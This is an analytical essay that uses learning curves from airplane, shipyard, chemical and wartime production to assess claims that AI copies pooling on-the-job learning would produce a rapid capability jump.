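# Organizational learning curves as a guide to how fast pooled AI learning would go

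## What a learning curve is, and the claim about pooled AI learning

A learning curve is the relation between how well an organization performs and how much experience it has. Researchers usually measure performance as cost, labor hours or defects per unit, and they measure experience as cumulative output, meaning everything the organization has produced since it started. They typically find that the work needed per unit falls as output accumulates, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

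Research on organizational learning curves began about ninety years ago with airplanes, and it has lately become relevant to artificial intelligence. Some writers expect that once AI systems learn on the job, as employees do, thousands or millions of copies of one system will pool what they learn, and AI's abilities will then jump. No developer has publicly shown a system that does this at such a scale, so nobody can check the expectation directly. But companies have long tried something similar, spreading what one plant learns to their other plants, and researchers have measured how well that works.

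A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to predict a new one. Someone planning a tunnel, for instance, can look up what earlier tunnels cost instead of relying only on the engineers' estimate. Here the past cases are firms and the new case is a population of AI copies. It is debatable whether the two are alike enough for this to work.

### Wright's airplanes

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published an article on what determines the cost of airplanes. He plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* recounts that the graphs showed a falling curve that flattened out, and that it became a straight line when Wright put both axes on a logarithmic scale. The data were thin despite years of collecting, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one series and fewer than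 40 in another.

Wright did not claim to have discovered that organizations learn. According to *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012), Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and the idea was already part of military procurement at least a decade earlier. He listed several different causes. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes interrupted them. Setup time for machines and fixtures was spread over more airplanes. Better tooling and standard procedures let the company use less-skilled labor.

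Only some of that is learning in the everyday sense. Spreading a fixed setup time over more airplanes lowers the cost of each one even if nobody learns anything. Mishina points out that the list matches, almost item for item, Adam Smith's explanation of why a pin factory is so productive, which was about the effects of dividing labor in a large operation.

### The formula

The usual equation for the curve is

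y = aQ^(-b)

where Q is cumulative output, y is the cost (or the hours) of the Qth unit, and a is the cost of the first unit. The power b is the learning exponent, and a larger b means faster learning. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b log Q, which is why Wright's curves straightened out on logarithmic axes.

When output doubles from Q to 2Q, the new unit cost is a(2Q)^(-b), which equals the old unit cost times 2^(-b). That multiplier does not depend on Q, so going from one unit to two cuts unit cost by the same percentage as going from one million to two million. The share of cost that remains after a doubling, 2^(-b), is the progress ratio. A ratio of 80% corresponds to an exponent b of about 0.32. Early work on airframes treated 80% as something like an industry standard, and *An Airframe Production Function*, a RAND Corporation study, calls the resulting curve both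 the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and the "Minus One-third Curve".

If the first unit takes 100 hours at an 80% ratio, the second takes 80, the fourth takes 64 and the eighth about 51. Saving the first 20 hours takes one extra unit of experience, saving the next 16 takes two more, and saving the 13 after that takes four. On a learning curve of this form, performance never stops improving, but each further improvement of the same percentage takes twice as much new experience as the last.

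Real curves can be steeper. At Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber, the average airframe took 142,837 direct labor hours in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. Mishina fitted the standard equation to the monthly records and got an exponent of 0.472, or 27.9% fewer hours with each doubling, though he argues that this simple fit is unreliable.

In the older literature, y does not always mean the labor cost of a single unit. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a review of the research since 1956, describes Wright's hypothesis as one about the cumulative average, the mean labor cost of all the airplanes built so far. On an 80% curve of that kind, if the first unit takes 100 hours, the first two average 80, so the second takes only 60. After the first few units the two versions have nearly the same slope, so a progress ratio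 from one is a fair guide to the other.

### Copies that learn

An AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. An instance is one running copy of the model. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, and they all start with identical abilities.

Developers generally freeze a model's weights before release, so using the model doesn't change them, as Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains. A few narrow products already work differently. An instance can still pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends unless something stores them. With continual learning, an AI system would improve through its own work after deployment and keep those improvements. Pooled learning would also combine what many instances have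 learned and share it with all of them.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, set out what he thought would follow in a June essay that is mostly pessimistic about the near term. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his own production work, and he found that the models did not get better with practice the way his human editors did. He called the lack of continual learning a huge problem and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him about the size of the problem.

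But once developers solve it, Patel expected a break in the trend. People keep most of what they learn on the job in their own heads, whereas copies of an AI could combine their lessons, so that "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world". He wrote that such a system might in effect become a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) quite rapidly, without further progress in algorithms.

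Patel had already described the organizational version of this in January 2025, in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagined a company staffed entirely by AI, in which a central model keeps sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing what they learn. Everything that millions of copies know, including tacit knowledge that people struggle to put into words, would reach every other copy intact. He argued that human firms cannot do this because people cannot be copied. He gave this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, but it is still the strongest form of the claim, and it already makes the comparison with firms.

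Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the rise might not be so rapid, because learning a lot from a little experience may take a great deal of computation. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while AI developers would soon use 10^27 to train one model, more than 3,000 times as many. If machines could learn as well as the best people from as little experience and with as little computation, vastly superhuman AI should follow almost at once. Greenblatt inferred that the first AIs to learn on the job will probably need either more experience or more computation than people do.

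### How the claim changed

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still described billions of humanlike intelligences that merge what they learn, but he now expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guessed that learning from deployment might follow a power law in the number of instances, the same mathematical form as Wright's curve, with AI copies in place of airplanes. He also expected continual learning to arrive gradually, with rival labs copying each advance, so that no lab would get far ahead.

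In August 2026, Patel argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. In his account, the lab with the best model attracts more users, who give the model harder work and more feedback, which improves it further. He predicted that leading labs, which currently have no lasting advantage over their rivals, would gain one.

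The June and December essays of 2025 are easier to reconcile than they look. Even if returns diminish among consultants, one model could still learn consulting, nursing and accounting at the same time. That model would have breadth, doing each job about as well as an experienced person. To become a superintelligence, it would also need either lessons from one job to improve its performance in others, or its performance within each job to keep improving well past the human level. The December essay suggests that the second route would be slow.

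The December and August arguments are harder to reconcile. A power law describes how much additional experience lowers costs, while the August argument is about who gets the experience. Suppose two labs are on the same 80% curve and one has twice the experience of the other. The more experienced lab's costs are 20% lower, and they stay 20% lower as long as the ratio is two to one, however much experience both labs accumulate. The gap widens only if that ratio grows.

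Patel's feedback loop could make it grow, but he doesn't estimate how strongly better performance would need to attract users. In a toy calculation, suppose performance (work done per hour) rises with experience Q as Q^b, and new experience arrives at a rate proportional to performance to the power m, where m measures how strongly use responds to quality. Experience then grows at a rate proportional to Q^(bm), and its percentage growth speeds up only if bm is greater than 1. With b at 0.32, a 1% improvement in performance would have to bring in more than 3% more use. That seems possible while customers can change models overnight, but it cannot continue once the leader has most of the customers. Patel also expects switching to become harder, because a company that changes models would lose an AI with months of context on its business. That would weaken the loop, since customers would be slower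 to leave a worse model.

The two essays seem to disagree about competition between labs. In December Patel observed that earlier supposed flywheels, such as data from chat users, had done very little to reduce competition. Eight months later he predicted a clear moat, and he does not say what changed his mind. Perhaps the December passage is about the first crude versions of continual learning and the August one is about a mature technology.

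### The argument in five premises

Patel does not lay his claim out as a formal argument. To get from copies that learn on the job to a capability jump (a rise in what AI systems can do that is much faster than the earlier trend), it needs something like the following:

1. More experience keeps improving performance.
2. Experience itself causes the improvement.
3. What is learned is kept.
4. Lessons from one workplace help in another.
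5. The experience of many copies counts as that of one learner.

**Conclusion:** pooled learning produces a capability jump.

All five conditions can hold to different degrees, so the conclusion depends on how strongly each one holds as well as whether it holds. A system could satisfy all five weakly and improve no faster than AI was improving anyway.

The power law weakens the argument at its first premise. The premise is true as stated, because more experience keeps helping under a power law, but the dispute is over how much a thousandfold increase in copies would help.

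The premise about causes gets the least attention in Patel's essays. He takes it that people become more capable mostly through experience in the relevant domain. Wright's list is a reason for caution, since costs in his factories fell along with cumulative output partly because engineers had designed better tools. If deliberate engineering does most of the work in a firm, then multiplying the number of workers would achieve little unless somebody also did the engineering. (AI copies might do that too, but then the forecast should rest on their engineering ability and not on how many hours they have worked.)

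Patel was most confident that lessons last when he wrote the essay on automated firms, in which every copy's knowledge survives in full. His experience with current tools was worse. In June 2025 he reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would often undo an optimization he had worked hard to reach with it, because it had condensed the session into a summary that left out the reason for the optimization.

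Patel has also supplied much of the case against easy transfer between workplaces. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would improve from its interactions with all its users. But he stressed that every company and job is different, and that knowledge of how a particular organization fits together cannot go into a shared training run. He argued that the online learning companies had shipped so far worked because every user taught the model the same thing. His example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which ones they accept.

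Even lessons that would be useful everywhere have to be combined in one model. Patel concedes that merging many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's set, though he expects developers to manage it eventually. A million copies that each work for one day accumulate more than 2,700 years of experience, but none sees how its decisions turned out a month later. Even so, a commenter on the December essay made a strong case that a collective of AIs might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill and still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering the data. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

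## How much more experience buys

A thousandfold increase in experience would help some organizations far more than others. Researchers have found learning curves in pizza franchises and bookshops as well as in semiconductor, ship and truck plants, but the slopes vary a lot. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) cites Dutton and Thomas's 1984 assessment of more than 200 studies, which found that learning rates differed widely both between industries and products and within the same or similar processes.

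Plants that do nearly the same work can learn at different speeds, so knowing the kind of work isn't enough to pick a progress ratio for forecasting how fast AI copies would learn. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 80% as a typical value, and Boeing's B-17 plant did better, at about 72%. The formula doesn't guarantee any improvement, because an organization with a ratio of 100% gains nothing however many times its experience doubles.

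### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose a thousand copies of an AI have each done a year of work, and a developer combines all their lessons perfectly. The pool then has 1,000 times the experience of a single copy, which is about 10 doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. A million copies give about 20 doublings. Cost then falls to the following shares of what one copy would reach alone:

| Progress ratio | Pool of 1,000 copies | Pool of 1,000,000 copies |
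|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.9% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At an 80% progress ratio, the pool of a thousand copies gets about nine times as much out of an hour of work as a lone copy does, and the pool of a million gets about 85 times as much. But a million copies at 90% get slightly less out of an hour than a thousand copies at 80%, so ten points of progress ratio matter more here than a thousand times as many copies.

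The gain also comes only once, because pooling moves a learner far along the curve but doesn't change the curve. After its first year the pool has 1,000 years of experience. Doubling that takes another year, the next doubling takes two, and the one after that takes four. A lone copy's doublings take just as long, so the pool and the lone copy stay a fixed factor apart, like the two labs on one curve.

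If a developer doubles its fleet of copies every year, the fleet's accumulated experience also doubles about once a year. At an 80% ratio, costs then fall by about 20% a year for as long as the expansion lasts. That would be an impressive but steady decline. To make it accelerate, the developer would have to keep raising the fleet's growth rate.

The table probably overstates the gain, because a trained model already starts with some experience. If training is worth 100 years of experience in some occupation, a thousand copies working for one year bring the total to 1,100 years. That is 11 times the starting point, or only about three and a half doublings. At an 80% ratio, cost falls to 46% of its level at release instead of 11%. Nobody knows the right figure for training, and it may well be close to zero for a company's private routines.

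It is also unclear how far to extend the line. Wright's longer series covered only about seven doublings, and a forecast for a million copies extends a curve of that kind by another thirteen.

### Plateaus

Real improvement often reaches a floor, which a straight line on logarithmic axes leaves out. Learning may not reduce some of a job's costs, such as the hours a consultant spends waiting for a client to reply. If that part makes up 20% of the original cost and the rest follows an 80% curve, a thousand copies bring the total down to 29% of the original and a million copies to 21%. The second thousandfold increase then cuts cost by about a quarter, compared with a factor of nine if there were no floor.

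Plateaus can also be temporary. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, recounts that Bryan and Harter found in 1899 that telegraph operators' scores stopped rising for stretches. The operators were still learning during this time, moving from recognizing letters to words and then phrases. Novikov adds that averaging different learners' results can produce a plateau that none of them went through. So a developer could not tell from a flat stretch alone whether an AI system had run out of things to learn.

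### Learning as a search for better methods

One explanation for the curve's shape is that producers improve by trying new methods, and a good method is harder to beat than a bad one. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, modeled this as a random search through a fixed population of technological possibilities.

In the simplest case, the cost of each possible method is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the producer keeps the cheapest method found so far. After t tries, the average cost of that method is 1/(1 + t). When the current cost is 0.1, one try in ten beats it, and a successful try halves the cost on average. When the current cost is 0.01, a successful try still halves it on average, but only one try in a hundred succeeds. Cost follows a power law because each improvement is the same size in percentage terms, on average, while the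 wait for the next one keeps doubling.

Muth's theory also fits some patterns that the standard power law leaves out. Costs fall more slowly at first than the power law implies, fall irregularly, and eventually stop falling.

In the simple case, each doubling of the number of tries halves the cost, which is much faster than in a typical factory. McNerney and colleagues got more realistic rates by letting the parts of a process affect one another. One of their examples is moving a box across a room, where a conveyor belt might replace a forklift. Such a change can also alter the cost of other steps. In their model, each change randomly redraws the costs of d components (the one the producer meant to change and d − 1 others), and the producer keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. This requires several random draws to turn out well together, which happens less often as costs fall.

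The learning exponent in this model is b = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component and d measures how many components a change to one affects. If γd is 3, the progress ratio is about 80%. If d doubles, so that γd is 6, the ratio is about 89%. The long-run rate depends on how connected the components are, not on how many there are. When some are more connected than others, the slowest to improve eventually dominates the total cost, and progress stalls for long periods between occasional big steps.

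In these models, only attempts to improve count, so a thousand copies that all follow the standard procedure add nothing to the search, however much they produce. (Whether output or deliberate effort drives improvement in real factories is a separate dispute.) The models may underestimate how quickly an intelligent searcher would improve. An AI that understood why a method worked could choose better things to try, and one discovery can make others possible.

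*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* presents an economic model of invention that allows for new possibilities of this kind. Researchers in the model also sample new techniques at random, but knowledge from past research can shift the range they sample from. The model is meant to explain a discouraging record. Research inputs had grown rapidly, but patents per researcher had fallen and productivity growth had not risen, even though the researchers understood what they were doing.

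### Learning as meeting rare cases

A different explanation starts from how often each situation comes up. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyzed a learner that remembers the right answer to every situation it has met and fails on every new one. Its error rate is therefore the chance that the next case is new. If situation i has probability p_i, the chance that it first comes up in case n + 1 is p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Adding this up over all situations gives the error rate after n cases.

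If a job consists of m equally common situations, the error rate after n cases falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). With 1,000 such situations, a learner that has seen 1,000 cases has a 37% chance that the next one will be new to it. After 10,000 cases, the chance is about 0.005%. Ten copies that pooled 1,000 cases each would therefore have learned practically the whole job, and expanding the pool to a million copies would add almost nothing.

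Most jobs are probably less even than that. In many kinds of data, including the words in a text, a few items are very common and many are rare. Suppose the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), where s is greater than 1. A smaller s means that rare situations make up more of the work. After n cases, the learner has met most situations with a frequency above about 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/s) most common ones. The error rate is the combined frequency of the rest, and it falls as n^(−(1 − 1/s)).

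| s | Chance that the next case is new, after 1,000 cases | After 1,000,000 cases | Equivalent progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% | 79% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 10% | 89% |

These figures leave out a constant that is close to 1 (Hutter gets 0.89 for s = 2). Hutter also looked at tails much thinner than these, in which each situation is rarer than the last by a constant factor. Even there the error rate falls only as 1/n, so doubling the number of cases halves it. The very fast decline of the even case is impossible when the supply of situations is endless.

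Factories have rare cases too. The plant that Egelman and colleagues studied made high-technology hardware components in thousands of variations for individual buyers. Its productivity fell when it did a lot of this customization, but that finding doesn't give a value for s.

A tail with s = 1.5 produces roughly the same 80% curve as the search model with γd = 3. Novikov, who derived the same long-tail formula for people, organizations and neural networks, warns that such curves reveal little about the mechanism behind them. Averaging many learners who each level off at their own speed can also produce a power law, and the differences between the curves show up only over a very wide range of experience. The mechanism still affects how a million copies should be deployed. They should experiment if improvement comes from search, and do as many different kinds of work as possible if it comes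 from encountering rare cases.

Novikov goes further and argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mostly on the work and only secondarily on the learner. If so, firms' learning curves would be a good guide to how AI copies learn the same work. But Dutton and Thomas found that plants with similar processes learned at different rates, which is hard to reconcile with Novikov's claim. The plants may have faced different mixes of orders and faults, but Novikov derives the claim from a model, so the factory evidence should probably count for more.

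These models also leave out generalization, the ability to apply what one learned from earlier cases to new ones. A bookkeeper who understands why one invoice was wrong will catch many other kinds of error. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes Hutter's memorization approach, along with several other explanations, as too limited to account for the successes of modern language and vision models.

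I expect generalization to help most with early learning, but it doesn't seem to remove the power law. Neural networks generalize, yet Hutter notes that their measured errors still fall as a power of the amount of data, with exponents below 1/2. Doubling the data therefore removes less than 30% of the error that more data could ever remove. Those measurements come from training on collected data, and learning on the job might go better or worse.

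### The millionth consultant

Patel's doubt about the millionth AI consultant amounts to a guess about s. Suppose each of a million copies handles 1,000 cases, for a billion in total. If s is 2, the last copy should expect about 0.03 new situations among its 1,000 cases, so about one copy in thirty would see anything new at that point. If s is 1.2, the last copy should expect about 32 new situations.

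One reply is that many jobs have a very long tail of rare situations, so even the billionth copy doing AI research or physical work might come across something that matters. Both sides could be right about different jobs, and Patel offers no measurement for consulting. The model also gives every situation equal weight, whereas a rare fraud or equipment failure can cost more than a year of routine mistakes.

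However, a long tail supports the idea of a capability jump less than it might seem to. With s at 1.2, there is always something left for another copy to learn, so the pool still fails 10% of the time after a million cases, down only from 11.2% after half a million. With a short tail, the copies master the job quickly and then have little left to learn.

Jobs with many steps are the best case for a sudden jump in performance. Suppose a job has 20 steps and any unfamiliar situation ruins the result. With s at 1.2, a learner with 1,000 cases behind it finishes about one job in 2,000, while one with a million cases finishes one in eight, though the error rate per step has fallen by only a factor of three. Novikov cautions that pass-or-fail scoring can change the apparent shape of a learning curve, and someone tracking errors per step would see no sudden change here. A customer who pays only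 for finished jobs would still notice the improvement.

### Copies that repeat one another

All of these figures assume that the copies share each lesson as soon as one learns it. Copies that work at the same time and merge their lessons later will keep duplicating each other's discoveries.

Novikov distinguishes between the chance that at least one member of a group has mastered the next situation and the chance that every member has. If a situation comes up once in 1,000 cases and a thousand copies have each handled 1,000 cases, at least one copy has almost certainly met it, but the chance that all of them have is close to zero. Until the developer merges the copies' lessons, a customer with this problem has a 37% chance of getting a copy that has never seen it, even though hundreds of others have.

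The long-tail model gives a rough estimate of how much learning is wasted when copies work separately. The number of different situations a learner meets in n cases grows as n^(1/s). In total, N separate copies therefore meet situations that are new to them about N^(1 − 1/s) times as often as one learner handling all the same cases in sequence. For a thousand copies, that is about three times as often when s is 1.2. When s is 2, it is about 32 times as often, and some 97% of the discoveries are repeats. Duplication is worst where the tail is short, because the copies mostly meet the same common situations.

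Merging fixes most of this quickly, even if the central model is updated with lessons only in batches, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel. After the first batch, most of what the pool hasn't seen is so rare that two copies seldom encounter the same new thing in the next batch. When s is 2, the factor of 32 drops to about 1.2 in a second batch of the same size. A developer would therefore gain most from merging early, while the copies are still learning the common cases.

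In Muth's model of search, a thousand independent tries are as good as a thousand tries in sequence, but copies with identical weights are unlikely to try independent things. Given the same problem, many will probably start with the same idea. And if the parts of a process affect one another, as McNerney and colleagues assume, two improvements that work separately may not work together. One copy might find a cheaper component that fits the old design but raises costs in a design that another copy has since changed. Combinations therefore have to be tested, and each test uses up another try.

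## Whether experience causes the improvement

The calculations about pooling treated firms' progress ratios as the effect of experience. But a firm's records show only that costs fell as output accumulated, and a growing firm usually also buys better machines, works in larger batches and borrows other people's inventions. If those changes produced most of the savings, pooling the experience of a million AI copies would achieve much less than a firm's learning curve suggests.

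In his 2012 review, Thompson accepts that the link between unit cost and cumulative output is one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but he objects that researchers called it organizational learning without enough direct evidence.

### The Liberty ships

For decades, some of the most admired evidence for learning came from shipyards. During the Second World War, 16 American yards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships, cargo ships of a single standard design, and labor productivity rose by about 40% a year. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping estimated how a yard's monthly output depended on its labor hours, its number of ways (the berths where workers assemble a hull), the date and its cumulative output. The exponent on cumulative output averaged 0.23, so each doubling of cumulative output went with about 17% more monthly output from the same labor and ways. The date made no significant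 difference. Rapping urged "extreme caution" about these results, but later economists mostly ignored this. Robert Lucas praised the Liberty program as an unusually clean experiment.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records from the National Archives to check whether experience explained the yards' productivity gains. He focused on Calship, a Los Angeles yard whose first ship took 1.73 million labor hours and whose last Liberty ship took about 475,000. Rapping had measured a yard's equipment by its number of shipways, which hardly changed, but investment continued. The initial plan for Calship's shipways and supporting facilities accounted for only a third of the investment the government eventually authorized there. The yard had already laid fifty keels when it got approval for $1.9 million of welding equipment and cranes that could lift larger prefabricated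 sections. Since equipment and cumulative output grew together, leaving equipment out of the estimate makes its effect look like an effect of experience.

The yards also started building ships before the yards themselves were finished. Thompson estimated that perhaps half of the wartime productivity growth came from how inefficiently they had built the first dozen or so ships. Learning also produces its largest savings early, so it is easy to mistake gains from completing a yard for gains from experience.

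Some of the savings came from lower quality. More than 10% of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. Thompson blames poor supervision and bonuses that encouraged welders to rush. The more productive the yard was when it built a ship, the more likely the ship was to crack.

In this 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that equipment, quality and a few smaller factors left almost nothing at Calship for learning to explain. His published 2001 version seems to have been less sweeping. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarize it as finding that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that labor productivity rose mostly because of additional capital. By that account, learning could still explain some of the increase, but much less than Rapping's figures suggest.

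Experience may have taught managers which equipment to buy, in which case the cranes were a product of learning. An admiral who helped run the program told Congress that extra spending often came from people at the yards thinking of something new they wanted. Thompson countered that on 16 January 1942, the day Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, officials approved $2.8 million for its prefabrication plant and welding facilities. The yard had launched only five ships by then, so new orders probably triggered the spending. But the dates don't show how managers chose what to buy, and they may have learned something about where the bottlenecks were from the nineteen keels the yard had already laid.

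Productivity gains that look like learning can also come from harder work. Lazonick and Brush re-examined a nineteenth-century cotton mill that another economist had used as an example of learning. They concluded that much of the mill's productivity gain may have come from managers getting more effort out of workers who were becoming less organized.

### Telling scale from experience

Economies of scale are hard to separate from learning while output is rising, because a factory is gaining experience and also running larger batches. The two are easier to distinguish when output drops, because savings from scale depend on current output and should disappear, while the factory keeps whatever experience it doesn't forget.

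Production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor hours per car kept falling. Mishina, however, found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped rising once production slowed, and he rejected cumulative output as the cause of the improvement. Lafond and colleagues, who studied many more products, report that Mishina's result does not hold in general in their data. They also found no convincing sign of economies of scale after allowing for experience and time.

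The armored car's falling labor hours are hard to explain by scale, but steady progress that would have happened regardless of Ford's output would explain them as well as learning does.

### A learning curve without learning

Suppose an industry's costs fall by a fixed percentage every year because of outside inventions, and experience has no effect at all. Suppose also that its output grows by a fixed percentage every year. Cumulative output then soon grows at the same rate as output. If a is the rate at which cost falls, g is the rate at which output grows and t is time, then

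log y = constant − at

log Q = constant + gt

where y is unit cost and Q is cumulative output, as before. Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

log y = constant − (a/g) log Q

which is Wright's straight line with a learning exponent of a/g.

If output grows 40% a year and cost falls 10% a year, the continuous rates are g = ln 1.4 = 0.336 and a = −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The slope is therefore about −0.31, almost exactly that of an 80% curve. Output doubles roughly every two years, and two years of 10% declines reduce cost by 19%.

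If the industry produced a thousand times as much next year, its costs would fall by 10%, as they would have anyway. But a forecaster who trusted this curve would expect a thousand times as much experience to cut costs by almost 90%.

The apparent progress ratio also depends on how fast the industry is growing. If costs fell 10% a year in two industries, one growing 20% a year would seem to be on a 67% curve and one doubling every year on a 90% curve. Some of the large differences in measured learning rates between industries could therefore come from differences in growth.

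Estimating the effects of time and experience together works badly when output grows steadily, because the logarithm of cumulative output then follows almost a straight line over time, making the two effects impossible to separate. Even when output fluctuates, the cumulative total smooths out most of the fluctuations. What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes an earlier comparison, by Lafond and others, of forecasts for 51 products and technologies. Forecasts based on experience and forecasts based on the date were about equally accurate in most cases. For solar panels, the two methods predicted nearly identical costs up to 2024.

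### When low costs raise output

In most markets, unlike in the cases so far, output grows partly because the product gets cheaper, so falling costs can cause experience to accumulate. What's New Under the Sun gives the example of an imaginary solar industry whose costs fall 20% every two years regardless of how much it produces. Each 20% price cut doubles demand, so cumulative output also doubles every two years, and the industry's costs follow an 80% learning curve exactly.

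Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, criticized the use of learning curves in climate and energy models on these grounds. In his model, as Lafond and colleagues set it out, cost falls with experience (with a true exponent b) and also with time (at rate a). Demand would grow at rate d if prices stayed constant, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. If everything grows steadily, someone who plots cost against cumulative output will measure an exponent of

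(a + bd) / (aε + d)

This equals b if a is zero, that is, if nothing improves with time alone. Otherwise the error can be large. Suppose that time alone cuts costs by 5% a year, demand would grow 10% a year at constant prices, and ε is 1. If the true exponent is 0.1, the measured one is 0.4. The industry then seems to be on a 76% curve, though experience alone would put it on a 93% curve.

If demand grows only because the price falls, d is zero and the measured exponent is 1/ε, whatever b is. The plot then shows how customers respond to price and nothing about learning. In the imaginary solar industry, ε is about 3.1, and 1/3.1 is the exponent of an 80% curve.

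If costs also fall over time for reasons other than experience, the measured exponent is too high whenever bε is below 1. Patel's feedback loop between use and quality runs away only above that same threshold, so a loop too weak to run away still inflates the measured exponent. Leading labs could have both the best models and the most experience even if their models had learned nothing from use.

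Adding a time trend may not settle whether experience causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues describe a 2012 simulation by Thompson in which costs depended only on time and persistent random shocks, and demand responded to price. Standard learning-curve estimates still found an effect of experience, although the simulation included none.

### War as an experiment

To measure the effect of experience, researchers need output to change for reasons unrelated to cost. Wartime procurement comes close to meeting this condition. Lafond and colleagues quote a 1943 statement by a review board that for a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders rose enormously, leveled off and then fell, so experience tracked time less closely than usual.

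The researchers assembled three sets of American data. The first has 152 series of monthly labor hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, including previously unpublished Ford records. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products. The third has indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with growing experience and how much with time. The last two columns below give their learning exponents as progress ratios and as the cost that would remain after a thousandfold increase in experience.

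| Data | Share of the decline due to time | Learning exponent | Progress ratio | Cost left after 1,000 times the experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 33% | 0.217 | 86% | 22% |
| Unit costs | 60% | 0.055 | 96% | 68% |
| Contract prices | 54% | 0.106 | 93% | 48% |

The researchers conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. This supports the premise that experience causes improvement, but at a slower rate than the usual figures suggest. A conventional fit to the labor-hour series, without a time trend, gives Wright's 80% curve, which would leave only 11% of the original labor hours per unit after about ten doublings of cumulative output.

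The two data sets that use prices or total costs are probably a better guide to what experience saves overall than the labor-hour data. A shipyard that replaces welders with machines uses fewer labor hours but has to pay for the machines. The labor-hour data also come mostly from aircraft, an industry that was improving unusually fast.

The estimates are less solid than they look in the table. Each product has only two costs, so the unit-cost result relies on assuming that every product has the same learning exponent and time trend. The contract-price result leaves out one branch, which bought common goods such as clothing at rising prices. When the researchers gave each remaining branch its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value. The results also depend on the researchers' estimates of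 how much experience producers had before the war. They report that time's share could not exceed about 70% without implausible assumptions about that experience.

Using wartime orders avoids the problem of low costs raising demand, but not the problem Thompson found at Calship, because a large order gives a factory both more experience and a reason to install cranes. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures on research spending for each product, and they acknowledge that their measure of experience also captures anything that tends to grow with it. Their result is good evidence that ordering more of a product makes it cheaper, but weaker evidence that people got better at the work by doing it.

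The time trend is also hard to interpret. In the labor-hour data it lowers hours per unit by 2.2% a month, which is much too fast for ordinary scientific progress. It probably reflects some of the wartime investment in equipment, and perhaps some lessons that spread between producers.

### Why anyone tried to cut costs

Studying a single factory can show learning more directly. What's New Under the Sun describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson of a car plant's first year of production after a major redesign. The plant made no major changes to its technology during the year, yet its defect rate fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes. One of the faults would have been hard to discover without making cars. Workers and auditors noticed that two neighboring parts sometimes fitted together badly. They traced the problem to a molded component whose shape varied too much, and a small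 change to the chemistry of the plastic fixed it.

Experience seems to have mattered much less at a large chemical company. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 of its specialty chemicals. They then used detailed cost and research records, and what staff told them, to find out why some costs had fallen faster than others. The products with the strongest learning curves were those the company had deliberately worked on, particularly through research into its production processes. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor guided that research.

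Cumulative output still predicted costs because the company expected products that had sold well to keep selling well, which gave it more reason to research them. A research project that saves $1 per kilogram is worth $1 million a year on a product that sells a million kilograms a year, but only $1,000 on one that sells a thousand. Costs therefore fell faster for popular products, and someone looking only at output and cost would have credited experience with savings that came from research.

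This is one company in one industry, and other companies may learn more from their production lines. But wartime demand doesn't rule out the same explanation, since managers with a large order book also expect future output. Wartime contracts may have weakened the incentive to cut costs, because the government renegotiated prices based on actual costs and so took back part of the savings, though a supplier that performed well could still hope for more orders.

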